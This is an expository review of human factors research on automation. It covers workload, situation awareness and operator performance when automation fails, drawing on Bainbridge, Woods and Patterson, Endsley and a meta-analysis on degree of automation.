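Automation does not have to raise workload in unexpected events. Woods and Patterson attribute clumsy automation to poor coordination between people and machines, which designers could improve. In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, also cited by Bainbridge, stress and workload were lower when processes were easy to control, whether by hand or with adequate automation. These were only correlations, but they suggest that the quality of the automation matters as well as the amount.

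### How one fault multiplies the work

Woods and Patterson also explain why work can grow so quickly after a fault, a process they call escalation. A fault disturbs connected parts of the system, which disturb others, so readings change in many places and alarms go off together. The operators then have more to watch, more possible explanations to consider and more plans to revise. They need knowledge that other people hold, and they have to tell anyone whose work the fault may affect. Some decisions also become irreversible after a deadline.

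Their main example is a leak during a space shuttle launch. A few minutes into the ascent, ground controllers noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. They recognised a leak at once and had to decide whether to abort. A quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the abort limit, so the ascent continued.

The controllers then had to inform the flight director and the rest of the team, and plan a response before the shuttle reached orbit. They wanted to protect the affected systems and also find out exactly what was wrong, but these aims conflicted. They decided to change the order in which the crew would shut down the power units to get more information about the leak. Someone had to tell the astronauts about the change. Controllers of other systems and the engineers who had designed the units began asking what the leak meant for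 them. There were meetings about the planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth, and more specialists joined.

The leak had a clear diagnosis and was within the agreed limits, but it still created work for a growing number of people long after the controllers had made the urgent decision. Mission control's shared voice channels reduced some of that work, because controllers could learn about the leak by overhearing the conversation with the flight director and didn't need separate briefings.

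Automation did not cause the leak, and escalation would occur even in a system with very little automation. The example therefore supports only part of the case against automation. It shows that faults create a lot of work, but the case depends on whether automation adds to that work.

Woods and Patterson base their principle on observations of real and simulated incidents in many fields, but their chapter includes no measurements of workload. They also say that operators adapt to avoid bottlenecks, for example by abandoning a system when they get busy, which hides evidence that the system fits the work badly. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a crew that struggles would count as evidence of clumsy automation even though a crew that copes may not count as evidence against it.

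### An illustration of average and peak load

The figures here are invented to illustrate how the mechanisms combine. Running a process by hand takes 60% of an operator's capacity, and a fault adds 30 points. With automation, the operator only monitors the process, which takes 25%. When a fault occurs, the automation returns control to the operator, who must then run the process, deal with the fault, regain an understanding of what is happening and find out what the automation has been doing.

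| Demand on the operator | Manual control | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine hour** | **60%** | **25%** |
| Running the process during a fault | 60% | 60% |
| Handling the fault | 30% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture | 0% | 20% |
| Questioning the automation | 0% | 15% |
| **Total during a fault** | **90%** | **125%** |

Suppose one hour in a hundred is faulty. The average demand is then

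manual control: (99 × 60% + 1 × 90%) ÷ 100 = 60.3%

with automation: (99 × 25% + 1 × 125%) ÷ 100 = 26%.

Automation more than halves the average workload. But during a fault, the operator of the automated system has more to do than anyone could manage, while the manual operator is busy but still coping. Ten minutes at 125% load contain 12.5 minutes of work, so 2.5 minutes of work go undone. Whether that matters depends on what the operator leaves out, which could be a log entry or a check on whether the diagnosis is right.

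The average hides the problem, as does a single workload rating for a whole hour. With these figures, average demand would be as high with automation as without it only if faults took up half of all working time. Woods and Patterson likewise judge the design of a new system by how the demands it creates fall across quiet and busy periods, and by whether operators can still manage their workload as a situation gets worse.

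If the operator takes back the whole process, any extra work makes the fault more demanding than it would have been under manual control. Whether the operator is overloaded depends on how much extra work there is. If rebuilding the picture and questioning the automation together took 10% instead of 35%, the total would be exactly 100% and the operator would just about cope. The 25% for monitoring may also be too low, given the earlier finding that people rate watching for rare events as hard work. A higher figure would reduce the routine saving without changing the load during a fault.

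### What would reverse the result

Changing what the automation does in a fault makes a large difference to the example.

| What happens in a fault | Demand on the operator |
|---|---|
| The operator takes back everything | 125% |
| Displays have kept the operator's picture current | 105% |
| Displays also make clear what the automation is doing | 90% |
| The automation keeps running the process and the operator handles the fault | 90% |
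| The automation shuts the process down safely and the operator then investigates | 65% |
| The automation handles the fault and the operator keeps monitoring | 25% |

Bainbridge favoured automating the response to some faults. Where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, even an operator who understood the situation perfectly could not act in time. She thought such systems needed a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and that nobody should build them if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended automating that too. An aircraft in flight cannot simply be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable.

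She also cites evidence that automation can help in an emergency if it keeps running. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth when something was wrong with the aircraft, apparently because they did not also have to fly it. They reported planning in less depth when the problem was outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling it. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better results on a single simple control task, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. So there is a good case for automation when workload is high, provided the operator does not have to take over just as a fault begins.

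Time helps because rebuilding the picture and questioning the automation are finite tasks. In the example, they take a total of 3.5 minutes of full attention. The operator is already using 90% of capacity to run the process and handle the fault, so finishing both tasks with the remaining 10% would take 35 minutes. A slow fault might allow that. For somewhat faster faults, Bainbridge suggests gaining time with responses that operators have practised on a realistic simulator until they are automatic. This works only for the kinds of failure the trainers anticipated. For unknown faults, she recommends training in general strategies. She also notes that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training because their operators get so little practice at work.

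Displays that keep the operator's picture of the process current would remove part of the load before the fault begins. In the example, this alone is not enough, because the operator still has to question the automation. Bainbridge also warned that a display ideal for normal running can hide the start of an abnormal condition, and that operators used to computer displays may lose them in an emergency. She speculated, based on memory research, that people might learn less about the process from a display they could read without effort, but she recognised that such a display always helps with fast reactions.

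### Later versions of the argument

Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (2018), a tribute that shares the original paper's main title. He accepts nearly all of the argument and thinks the problems will persist, because no developer can guarantee a system free of unforeseen faults. As long as that is true, people will want an operator on hand, who will face the difficulties Bainbridge described.

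Strauch adds several ironies to Bainbridge's. Automation can erode a good operator's skills, but it can also hide the weaknesses of an operator who was never very good. Designers keep adding functions because the technology allows it, and training does not keep up, so people can qualify to run a system without fully understanding it. Bainbridge was mostly worried about abnormal conditions, but Strauch expects operators to have trouble recognising some of the system's normal states as well. They may then have to question the automation when nothing has failed.

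Strauch also reports that accidents have become less frequent in aviation, oil refining, nuclear power and other industries, which critics of automation have to explain. When Bainbridge was writing, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. More than three decades later, Strauch could find only one fatal US accident involving a commercial jet since 2009. He credits more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. Some of the improvements he lists are automated, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead.

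This counts against using Bainbridge's paper as a general case for less automation, but it does not refute her argument, which was about how hard a fault is to handle when it occurs. Faults could be harder to handle and still cause fewer accidents in total if they are much rarer. If later generations of pilots are less skilled, as she feared, other improvements have so far more than made up for it.

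Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, puts more weight on situation awareness. She writes that automation may reduce manual workload much of the time, but that mental workload often increases at critical times. She also restates her "automation conundrum", that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This lack of awareness may explain why, in the routine-failure trade-off, people and machines perform poorly together after a failure.

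Her new ironies concern artificial intelligence that learns from data. In brief, she argues that:

- it is still not very intelligent
- people understand it less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive
- people get worse at compensating for its shortcomings as it becomes more capable
- its limits and biases become harder to see
- the more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

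The first of these has dated fastest because it describes the systems of early 2023. The argument about workload requires only that a system sometimes fails or meets a case it cannot handle. The second matters most here because an operator can learn over the years how a conventional autopilot behaves, but a system that continues to learn may change without the operator noticing. The operator's mental model is then out of date, and it takes longer to find out what the system is doing. In the invented example, the 15% for questioning the automation would go up.

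Endsley's remedies are close to Bainbridge's. She wants displays that show in real time what a system detects, what it is about to do and how well it can handle the current situation. Longer explanations can help people learn how a system works, but she warns that they can overload someone who must decide quickly, much as Woods and Patterson had found with expert systems. She also wants transfers of control to give people enough time to rebuild their awareness. Two meta-analyses she cites found that more transparent systems improved awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems.

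Her evidence that mental workload increases at critical times comes largely from reviews of aviation accidents. These reviews can show that crews struggled to take over from automation, but not how they would have managed the same fault if they had been flying by hand all along.

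## Experiments that measure workload and awareness together

In a simulator, experimenters can make a task easier or harder and measure the operator's workload and awareness each time, which is not possible in an accident review. Few researchers have measured the two separately in this way, and their results are less clear-cut than one would expect from the theory of limited attention.

### A group result that many individuals did not share

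In the 2024 experiment by Endsley and colleagues, participants operated unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task. The researchers measured workload with participants' own ratings and with a secondary task. Overall, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, as the theory predicts. But awareness correlated with both workload measures in only about a fifth of participants. It correlated with just one measure in half of them, and with neither in the other 30%. The researchers had not expected people to differ so much.

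Across a group of operators, average workload can rise while average awareness falls, even if no individual operator shows both changes. Suppose two operators each start with a workload of 40 and answer 80% of awareness questions correctly, and the experimenter then gives them more vehicles to run. One works harder, so her workload rises to 80 and her awareness stays at 80%. The other carries on as before, so his workload stays at 40 and his awareness drops to 48%. Average workload rises from 40 to 60, and average awareness falls from 80% to 64%. A supervisor who looked only for signs of high workload would worry about the first operator and miss the second, whose awareness fell.

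Imprecise measurement could also hide real links. As an invented example, suppose the true correlation within each person is −0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences. The expected observed correlation is then about −0.42. With 12 measurements per person, a standard test cannot distinguish a correlation from chance unless it is stronger than about 0.58, so most participants would appear to show no link even though all of them had one. Some of the 30% may likewise be people whose awareness did depend on their workload.

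### What controllers lost track of

*Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) looked more closely at what controllers lose awareness of. Endsley and Rodgers showed 20 experienced controllers from the Atlanta control centre re-creations of 14 real operational errors, in which a controller had let aircraft get closer than the rules allowed. The rules required at least 5 miles of horizontal separation or 1,000 feet of vertical separation (2,000 feet at high altitude).

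Each re-creation replayed the radar picture and voice communications from the ten minutes before the error. The screen went blank twice, once two minutes before the error and once as it happened. Each time, the controllers marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map and answered questions about it. They then used the NASA-TLX to rate the workload they would have felt if they had been in charge.

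On average, the controllers reported 8.0 of 12.8 aircraft. They misplaced these by an average of 9.6 miles, almost twice the required separation, although some aircraft may have moved while the controllers were looking elsewhere. For the aircraft they remembered, they gave the correct altitude 60% of the time, the correct heading 48% and the correct speed 28%.

Their recall got worse as traffic increased, but it was less closely related to the workload they reported. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each kind of knowledge that each measure accounts for.

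| What the controllers knew | Number of aircraft | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft were present | 33% | 6% |
| Speed | 15% | 2% |
| Which aircraft would soon leave the sector | 13% | 2% |
| Altitude | 8% | less than 1% |
| Which aircraft were still carrying out an instruction | 7% | 6% |
| Heading | 4% | 5% |
| Which pairs had a separation problem | less than 1% | 2% |

The number of aircraft had a statistically significant relationship with everything in the table except separation problems. Rated workload had a statistically significant relationship only with the aircraft present, heading and unfinished instructions.

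Part of the 33% comes from a limit on how many aircraft a controller can remember. A controller who can remember eight scores 100% when there are eight and 50% when there are sixteen, even if equally attentive both times. But the controllers also knew less about the aircraft they did remember, which this limit doesn't explain. Endsley and Rodgers found that recall fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft.

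Controllers seem to have stopped keeping track of aircraft that needed nothing from them at that moment, including those that were not in conflict and those that the controller in the recording had already instructed. Participants identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not finished carrying out an instruction. With two freezes per recording, the experiment could not establish a more detailed order of priority. Endsley and Rodgers regard the pattern as sensible prioritising that works most of the time. However, a controller who stops watching an aircraft after instructing it may not notice that the pilot misheard.

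Controllers correctly identified 86% of the pairs of aircraft that had lost separation or were about to, and they did about as well in heavy traffic as in light. But two minutes before an error, they named the two aircraft involved in only 6 of 56 viewings (about 11%), compared with 47 (about 84%) when the error happened. Some of the errors may not have been foreseeable two minutes ahead, because the instruction that caused the conflict may have come later. That would also explain the high overall figure. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that busy controllers still recognise current or imminent conflicts, but much weaker evidence that they still anticipate later ones.

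Rated workload was higher at the time of the error than two minutes earlier, even though the number of aircraft was not. The increases were clearest on the performance and frustration scales and weaker for mental demand and effort. Watching an error happen could easily produce that pattern, so the ratings don't establish that high workload caused the errors. Endsley and Rodgers accept that they cannot tell whether the higher workload or the error came first.

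The main limitation is that these controllers only watched recorded traffic. Endsley and Rodgers compare them with trainees who controlled simulated traffic in an earlier experiment by Mogford and Tansley. The trainees gave 82% of headings and 53% of speeds correctly, far more than the experienced controllers who watched. Endsley and Rodgers think this suggests that passive monitoring reduces awareness, and they warn about automation that would leave controllers with little else to do. They may be right, but the comparison is loose. The recordings also had about 50% more traffic than the Atlanta centre usually handled, and the controllers joined each situation partway through.

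### Does a better memory help?

People who can hold more in working memory might keep better track of a situation. The drop in recall above eight to ten aircraft fits this idea, and Endsley and Rodgers attributed two of the 14 original errors partly to a controller forgetting something. However, they did not measure the controllers' memory capacity, so their results cannot show whether those with better memories had better awareness.

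If the screen is blank, people have to answer from memory, so those with good memories could score better even if they followed the traffic no more closely than anyone else. The experimenter would also need a measure that depends less on recall, such as how soon each person notices that two aircraft are converging.

### When people rate their own awareness

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 postgraduate students and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones closed in on it. Participants followed events on screens, through a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard while the screens were off, or with both. They took as long as they liked, then reported how many hazards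 there were, where they were and in what order they had approached. After each trial, they rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX.

Participants reported higher workload and lower awareness when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. With screens alone, the average SART awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. This difference is limited evidence that load erodes awareness, because SART adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of demand. Based on the averages in the paper, higher demand ratings lowered the drone score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while higher attention ratings raised it by 2.4. Without the demand ratings, the drone would have scored slightly higher than the car.

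Wang and colleagues also report a stable coupling between awareness and workload. They correlated NASA-TLX scores with the demand part of SART, in which people rate how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. The correlations were between 0.55 and 0.90 across the six combinations of vehicle and interface. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings by control room operators in which SART's demand and attention scales grouped with several NASA-TLX scales, while understanding formed a separate group. The correlations therefore probably arise because people who find a situation demanding report this on both questionnaires, and they do not show that workload reduces what people know.

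The vest raised rated awareness without a significant change in workload. For the drone, the average awareness rating rose from 16.0 with the screens to 21.5 with the vest alone, even though participants using only the vest could see nothing. Lower ratings of demand accounted for 3.3 points of that 5.5-point increase. Participants may have known more about the hazards with the vest, or they may have felt surer because they had less to interpret. They also reported where the hazards were, which could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper analyses only the ratings.

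### Sudden and gradual changes in load

A fault can raise an operator's load within seconds, and the surprise might do harm beyond the extra work. *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation* (Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 21 students, each managing 16 simulated unmanned aircraft. Their main task was to spot targets in video feeds. Every 20 seconds they also had a secondary task, such as fixing a fuel leak, answering a message or steering an aircraft away from a no-fly zone.

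Each student did four 15-minute sessions. Three to five feeds were active in the low-load session and 13 to 16 in the high-load session. In the other two, load rose from low to high five times, either one feed at a time or all at once. The researchers excluded five students because the eye tracker lost too much data.

| Load during the session | Targets found | Time to respond to a target | Secondary jobs done correctly | Time to respond to a secondary job |
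|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 2.4 seconds | 88% | 5.1 seconds |
| High | 58% | 3.4 seconds | 90% | 5.0 seconds |
| Rising gradually | 70% | 2.9 seconds | 97% | 3.9 seconds |
| Rising suddenly | 72% | 2.9 seconds | 96% | 3.7 seconds |

Sudden and gradual rises in load did not produce significantly different results, and the changes themselves do not seem to have done any extra harm. In the session with sudden rises, load was high for two-thirds of the time. About 30% of active feeds had a target, and more feeds were active under high load, so nearly nine in ten targets would have appeared during those periods. If students had performed as they did under steady low and high load, they would have found about 61% of all the targets, but they found 72%.

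This result is only modestly reassuring about real faults, because the rises came in a regular cycle that students could learn to expect. The scores also cover the whole 15 minutes, which would hide a brief lapse just after each rise.

Other researchers have found that changes in demand do disrupt performance. In *Effects of warned and unwarned demand transitions on vigilance performance and stress*, Helton, Shaw and colleagues (2008) had 120 people watch for signals that were either easy or hard to see. Some switched between the two, with or without a warning, and the switches made their later performance less stable. Moacdieh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cox-Fuenzalida in which a sudden increase in load harmed people's ability to pick out sequences of digits. Those tasks were much simpler than managing 16 aircraft. People with several jobs to do may be able to cope with a rise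 in load by changing how they divide their attention. Neither Moacdieh and colleagues nor Helton, Shaw and colleagues tested awareness directly, so it remains unclear how a sudden rise in load affects awareness.

The students did better on the secondary tasks while load was changing than under steady low load. It is hard to believe they had more spare attention then, and Moacdieh and colleagues think they changed their strategy. Under steady low load, the students also scanned the screen more widely and less efficiently.

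### When there is too little to do

Very light work can leave operators less aware, too. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Nine events in each half hour needed a response. When an aircraft's altitude reading turned to "XXX", the students always noticed, usually after about 9 seconds. Two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path were harder to spot, because the students had to compare readings. They missed about 4% of these pairs in the first hour and 13% in the second, and their average response time rose from 19 to 28 seconds.

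These students were not controllers and had nothing else to do. Pigeau and colleagues, whose work the National Research Council also reports, tested 16 experienced air defence operators at their usual consoles. The operators became slower over time only for one kind of radar track, with one size of sector, and on the night shift. Long periods of watching can therefore impair professionals too, though apparently in narrower circumstances.

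Researchers disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe two possibilities: too little work may leave people under-aroused, so their attention drifts, or sustained watching may reduce their capacity until they can no longer keep up the effort.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue for the second explanation in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They reviewed research on different watching tasks, workload ratings, brain activity and stress. People became less engaged and more distressed during such tasks, especially harder ones. The National Research Council reports an experiment by Warm that also supports this explanation. People monitoring a simulated air traffic display rated their workload lower when they had advance notice of a conflict, although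 the notice left them with less to do. If boredom caused the strain, the notice should have made it worse. Helton and Russell (2015) add that resource theory attributes the decline to specific mental resources, not to a general loss of willpower.

Young and Stanton proposed in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002) that attentional capacity shrinks when a job demands little, so the operator has less to draw on if demand then rises. In a companion paper, *Attention and automation*, they argued that too little mental work can harm performance at least as much as too much.

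Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator with four levels of automation, using a secondary task to measure workload and eye movements to judge capacity. *How low is too low?*, a chapter in a book on driving automation, describes the first experiment in the series. Thirty people drove manually, with automatic speed and distance control, with automatic lane centring, and with both systems. Young and Stanton found that some levels of automation clearly reduced workload, and they considered the eye-movement results the most striking evidence.

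Nobody can observe capacity directly. A driver with less attention available may look the same as one who has plenty but is using little of it. In Kahneman's older model, effort falls when a task is easy, but the limit stays the same. The two accounts give different predictions only if shrunken capacity takes time to grow back. If it does, a driver would handle a sudden hazard worse after an easy stretch than after a moderately busy one, even if they were watching the road equally closely in both cases.

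The experiment by Moacdieh and colleagues does not settle whether the theory is correct. They considered their results consistent with it because the students did the secondary jobs best when load alternated between low and high. But the students did those jobs just as badly under steady high load, when capacity should have been largest, and they did the main job best under steady low load. The sudden jumps came after only a minute of light work, which may be too short for capacity to shrink.

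An operator can miss an event on a quiet display while watching closely or after ceasing to watch. The original errors that Endsley and Rodgers studied included one with two aircraft in the sector and one with three, but we cannot tell from the number of aircraft whether the controller was still watching. Such errors also do not prove that light traffic is more dangerous, since controllers may spend more of their time working in it.

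### Why the measures disagree

Measures of workload and awareness often disagree because they record different things. In the Atlanta experiment, the number of aircraft explained only about 6% of the variation in rated workload, calculated from the published test of the relationship. Ratings also reflect how people feel about the outcome, and a secondary task partly measures which tasks they prioritize.

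A workload rating also covers several minutes, while a freeze tests awareness at one moment. An operator could lose track for 30 seconds during a busy spell, recover before the freeze, and then report a high workload but score well on awareness, and both measurements would be accurate.

Experimenters also control only the taskload. If they randomly assign people to harder and easier versions of a task, they can show that the harder version reduces awareness, but not that greater effort was the cause, because people decide how much effort to make. The Atlanta experiment provides weaker evidence of cause because it used recorded traffic, which the experimenters did not set. The busiest recordings also tended to be the most complex, so some of the effect attributed to the number of aircraft may have come from other difficulties.

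Disagreement between workload and awareness measures can be useful if researchers examine each operator separately. If an operator reports more work and awareness stays steady, the extra effort is probably maintaining awareness, at least for now. An operator who loses awareness without reporting more work may have stopped attending to part of the task. Group averages would hide the difference between these two operators.

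Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, designed an experiment that allows this kind of comparison at both ends of the range. Participants did a multitasking exercise at three levels of difficulty and a vigilance task. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and workload with NASA-TLX. They also recorded brain activity, which might eventually let researchers track awareness without interrupting people.

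Freezes would still be useful for studying a sudden rise in load if experimenters varied the timing. Some participants could answer questions five seconds after the rise and others after a minute or more. Experimenters could then use the difference in scores to estimate how long people take to regain awareness, which they cannot do with an average over the whole session.

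## Experiments in which the automation fails

To study automation failure, experimenters let people work with reliable automation for a while and then remove it without warning. They usually compare several degrees of automation, often including fully manual work. After the failure, everyone does the same job manually. If the experimenters assigned people to conditions at random, any systematic difference in their performance after the failure comes from what they were doing before it.

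Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose their skill and their awareness of what the process was doing. These experiments mostly test the loss of awareness, because an hour in a laboratory is too short for much skill to fade. They may therefore understate how badly an operator would cope after ten years of monitoring an automated system.

### Slower decisions

In one of the best-known examples, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had kept less control took longer to decide what to do, and the delays were associated with poorer situation awareness.

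Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only watches the expert system make a navigation decision can follow along without working out what each option would mean, as they would have to if they were deciding themselves. When the system fails, they have to start that work.

Rated workload did not differ significantly between the levels of automation. The experiment is good evidence that automation can leave people slower to take over, but it does not show that they were slower because they had too much to do. If the ratings covered the whole session, they could have missed a short peak in workload just after the failure.

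### The evidence for a trade-off

Supporters of the routine-failure trade-off expect this pattern to be general. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), illustrate it with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. The more automated the software, the more it should help surgeons while it works, and the worse they should do when it fails.

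Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by each outcome, such as performance after a failure. Two conditions got different outcome ranks only if the difference was statistically significant.

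They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranked data. It runs from −1 to +1 and compares every pair of conditions:

tau = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs whose outcomes differ).

Suppose an experiment compares manual work with medium and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions. If performance improves significantly at each step, all three pairs are in the expected order and tau is +1. If performance is significantly better with high automation than in the other two conditions, but those two don't differ significantly from each other, two pairs are in the expected order and the third is tied, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

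The table gives the average tau for each outcome. A positive value means that the outcome went up as the degree of automation rose.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value | Effect of more automation in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, routine work | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Main task, after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 1 better, 3 little or no effect, 5 worse |
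| Secondary task, routine work | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 3 better, 5 no effect |
| Secondary task, after a failure | 3 | 0 | none | 3 no effect |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 2 higher, 4 no effect, 6 lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 2 higher, 4 no effect, 5 lower |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The other results are in the direction the trade-off predicts, but their statistical significance depends on the choice of test. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction and are defensible when the prediction was made before the results were known. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the improvement in routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05.

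The result for performance after a failure also depends heavily on two experiments, which had taus of −1 and −0.82. Their teams overlapped and included people who also wrote the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments average about −0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p is about 0.14, again one-tailed). The two experiments may still be right, but with only nine in total, the average could easily have come out differently.

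The awareness result has a different weakness, because only some of the experiments tested awareness directly, with methods such as SAGAT. In the others, the researchers inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following bad advice from the automation or failing to act because it had raised no alarm. Poor awareness may well cause such errors, but they also count as poor performance when automation fails, so it is harder to use the awareness scores to explain the performance scores.

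Ranks also discard the size of an effect. An experiment in which automation makes people 5% slower after a failure gets the same tau as one in which it makes them five times slower, if both differences are significant. A small experiment is less likely to find a significant difference, and so more likely to score zero, but it counts as much as a large one in the average.

Designers need to know the size. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a benefit *B* in each routine hour and an extra cost *C* in each hour with a failure, compared with a lower degree. If a proportion *p* of hours have a failure, the higher degree is worthwhile when

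*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If the loss in an hour with a failure (*C*) is 49 times the gain in a routine hour (*B*), more automation is a net benefit as long as fewer than 2% of hours have a failure. If the loss is 199 times the gain, the limit is 0.5%. The meta-analysis supports the claim that *B* is usually positive and, less firmly, that *C* is too. It can't establish how large either is, so a designer can't use it to determine which side of the limit a system falls on.

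### Is the operator busier after the failure?

Only three of the 18 experiments tested how well people did a secondary task after the automation failed, and none found that the degree of automation made a difference. The small number of such tests is the main gap in the evidence, because a secondary task is the measure most likely to detect a short rise in load. The meta-analysis reports rated workload in a single column, without separating ratings of routine work from ratings of the failure.

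In two of the three experiments, people tended to do worse on the main task after a failure as the degree of automation rose, though this pattern was more consistent in one experiment than in the other. The degree of automation showed no effect on the secondary task. People may have kept up the secondary task at the expense of the main one, regardless of their instructions. The failure may also have been equally demanding for everyone. Or people with more automation may have noticed the failure later and then had about as much to do as everyone else.

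An operator who has not noticed that the automation has failed may perform badly without working any harder than before. Workload may rise later, when the operator discovers the problem and has less time left to deal with it. A workload rating or secondary task given in the first minute after the failure would miss that rise.

A larger jump in load does not necessarily mean a higher peak. Suppose a fault takes a manual operator from 60% of capacity to 90%, and an operator with automation from 25% to 90%. The second operator's load jumps by 65 points rather than 30, and the fault may well be more of a shock, but both operators are equally busy during it. To show that automation raises the peak, an experimenter has to compare load during the failure across degrees of automation, because comparing each person's load before and after the failure measures only the jump.

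Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) used a design closer to the one this question needs. Thirty-six people played the part of a payload specialist, an astronaut who looks after a spacecraft's cargo or experiments, and moved a simulated robotic arm to a series of targets. Depending on how much help they had, they steered by hand, followed a recommended path on the display, or let the automation steer. A second kind of automation recommended camera views. The researchers studied performance and perceived workload in routine scenarios and in scenarios where either the steering automation or a hazard-avoidance system failed.

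In Li and colleagues' experiment, performance improved and workload fell as reliable automation took over later stages of the task. When the automation failed, the same increase in automation severely harmed performance. Li and colleagues attribute this to complacency, in which people stop checking a system that has been working well, and to a bias towards accepting what it does. The workload result they report is the reduction under reliable automation, so the experiment supports the claim that failures harmed performance much more directly than any claim that they raised workload.

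The same research project produced a computer model of where operators look, which predicted that they would check the relevant display less often as the automation did more. Its predictions of how well people would respond to the failure correlated at 0.97 with the results across the three degrees of automation. This is weak evidence because the correlation is based on only three averages. Unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 16% of the time.

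Workload before the failure might matter too, since a busy person may check the automation less often and someone with too little to do may lose focus. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), an experiment in simulated air traffic control, tested which states predicted how well people took over. It reports no effect of workload, but trust did predict performance. People with average or high trust in the automation did worse after a failure when their trust was above their own usual level. This fits an explanation based on where people direct their attention better than one based on spare capacity.

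The other experiments in the meta-analysis suggest that workload and awareness often fall together. Across the eight experiments that reported both, the more clearly automation reduced rated workload, the more clearly it tended to reduce awareness, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sets of taus. This is only a hint, because the experiments are few and each tau is crude. But it is what one would expect if part of the effort automation saves is the effort of keeping track of the situation.

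Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is an exception, but it fits the same explanation. In their control task, rated workload and awareness both tended to rise with the degree of automation, so a higher workload rating did not mean that people had lost track of the task. They may have used the effort they saved to monitor it, or the automation may have given them more to monitor.

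### Letting the machine choose

The 2014 meta-analysis also looked for a point at which more automation becomes especially risky. It suggested that this point might lie between analysing information, such as predicting that two aircraft will come too close, and choosing an action, such as which one to turn.

Six experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary. Their average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, against −0.34 for all nine experiments that measured it. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because only two of the six have a score for performance after a failure in the published table. These are the same scores of −1 and −0.82 that strongly affect the overall average. Their mean is −0.91, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

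The boundary is still plausible. The researchers relate it to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember material better if they produced it themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to think about the state of the system and is likely to remember it, while one who only approves a recommendation can skip some of that thinking. Endsley and Kiris had explained their results similarly. The robotic-arm experiment is also consistent with this explanation, because people went from following a displayed path to letting the machine steer. But the experiment changed who moved the arm as well as who chose the movement, so it cannot isolate the effect of choosing.

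This matters for a popular recommendation to use a medium amount of automation. Li and colleagues endorse it because a medium stage gave their participants enough help in routine work and avoided the potentially catastrophic outcomes. Li and Wickens were more doubtful in the meta-analysis they wrote with their co-authors. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and suspected that every increase added some risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern.

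That advice is reasonable where operators have time to choose. It helps much less with a fault that develops within seconds, for which Bainbridge had wanted a reliable automatic response. It also adds to routine workload, because operators have to make choices that automation would otherwise make for them.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the results might therefore be a poor guide to complex work. They looked at the other four experiments separately and found hardly any sign of the predicted effects.

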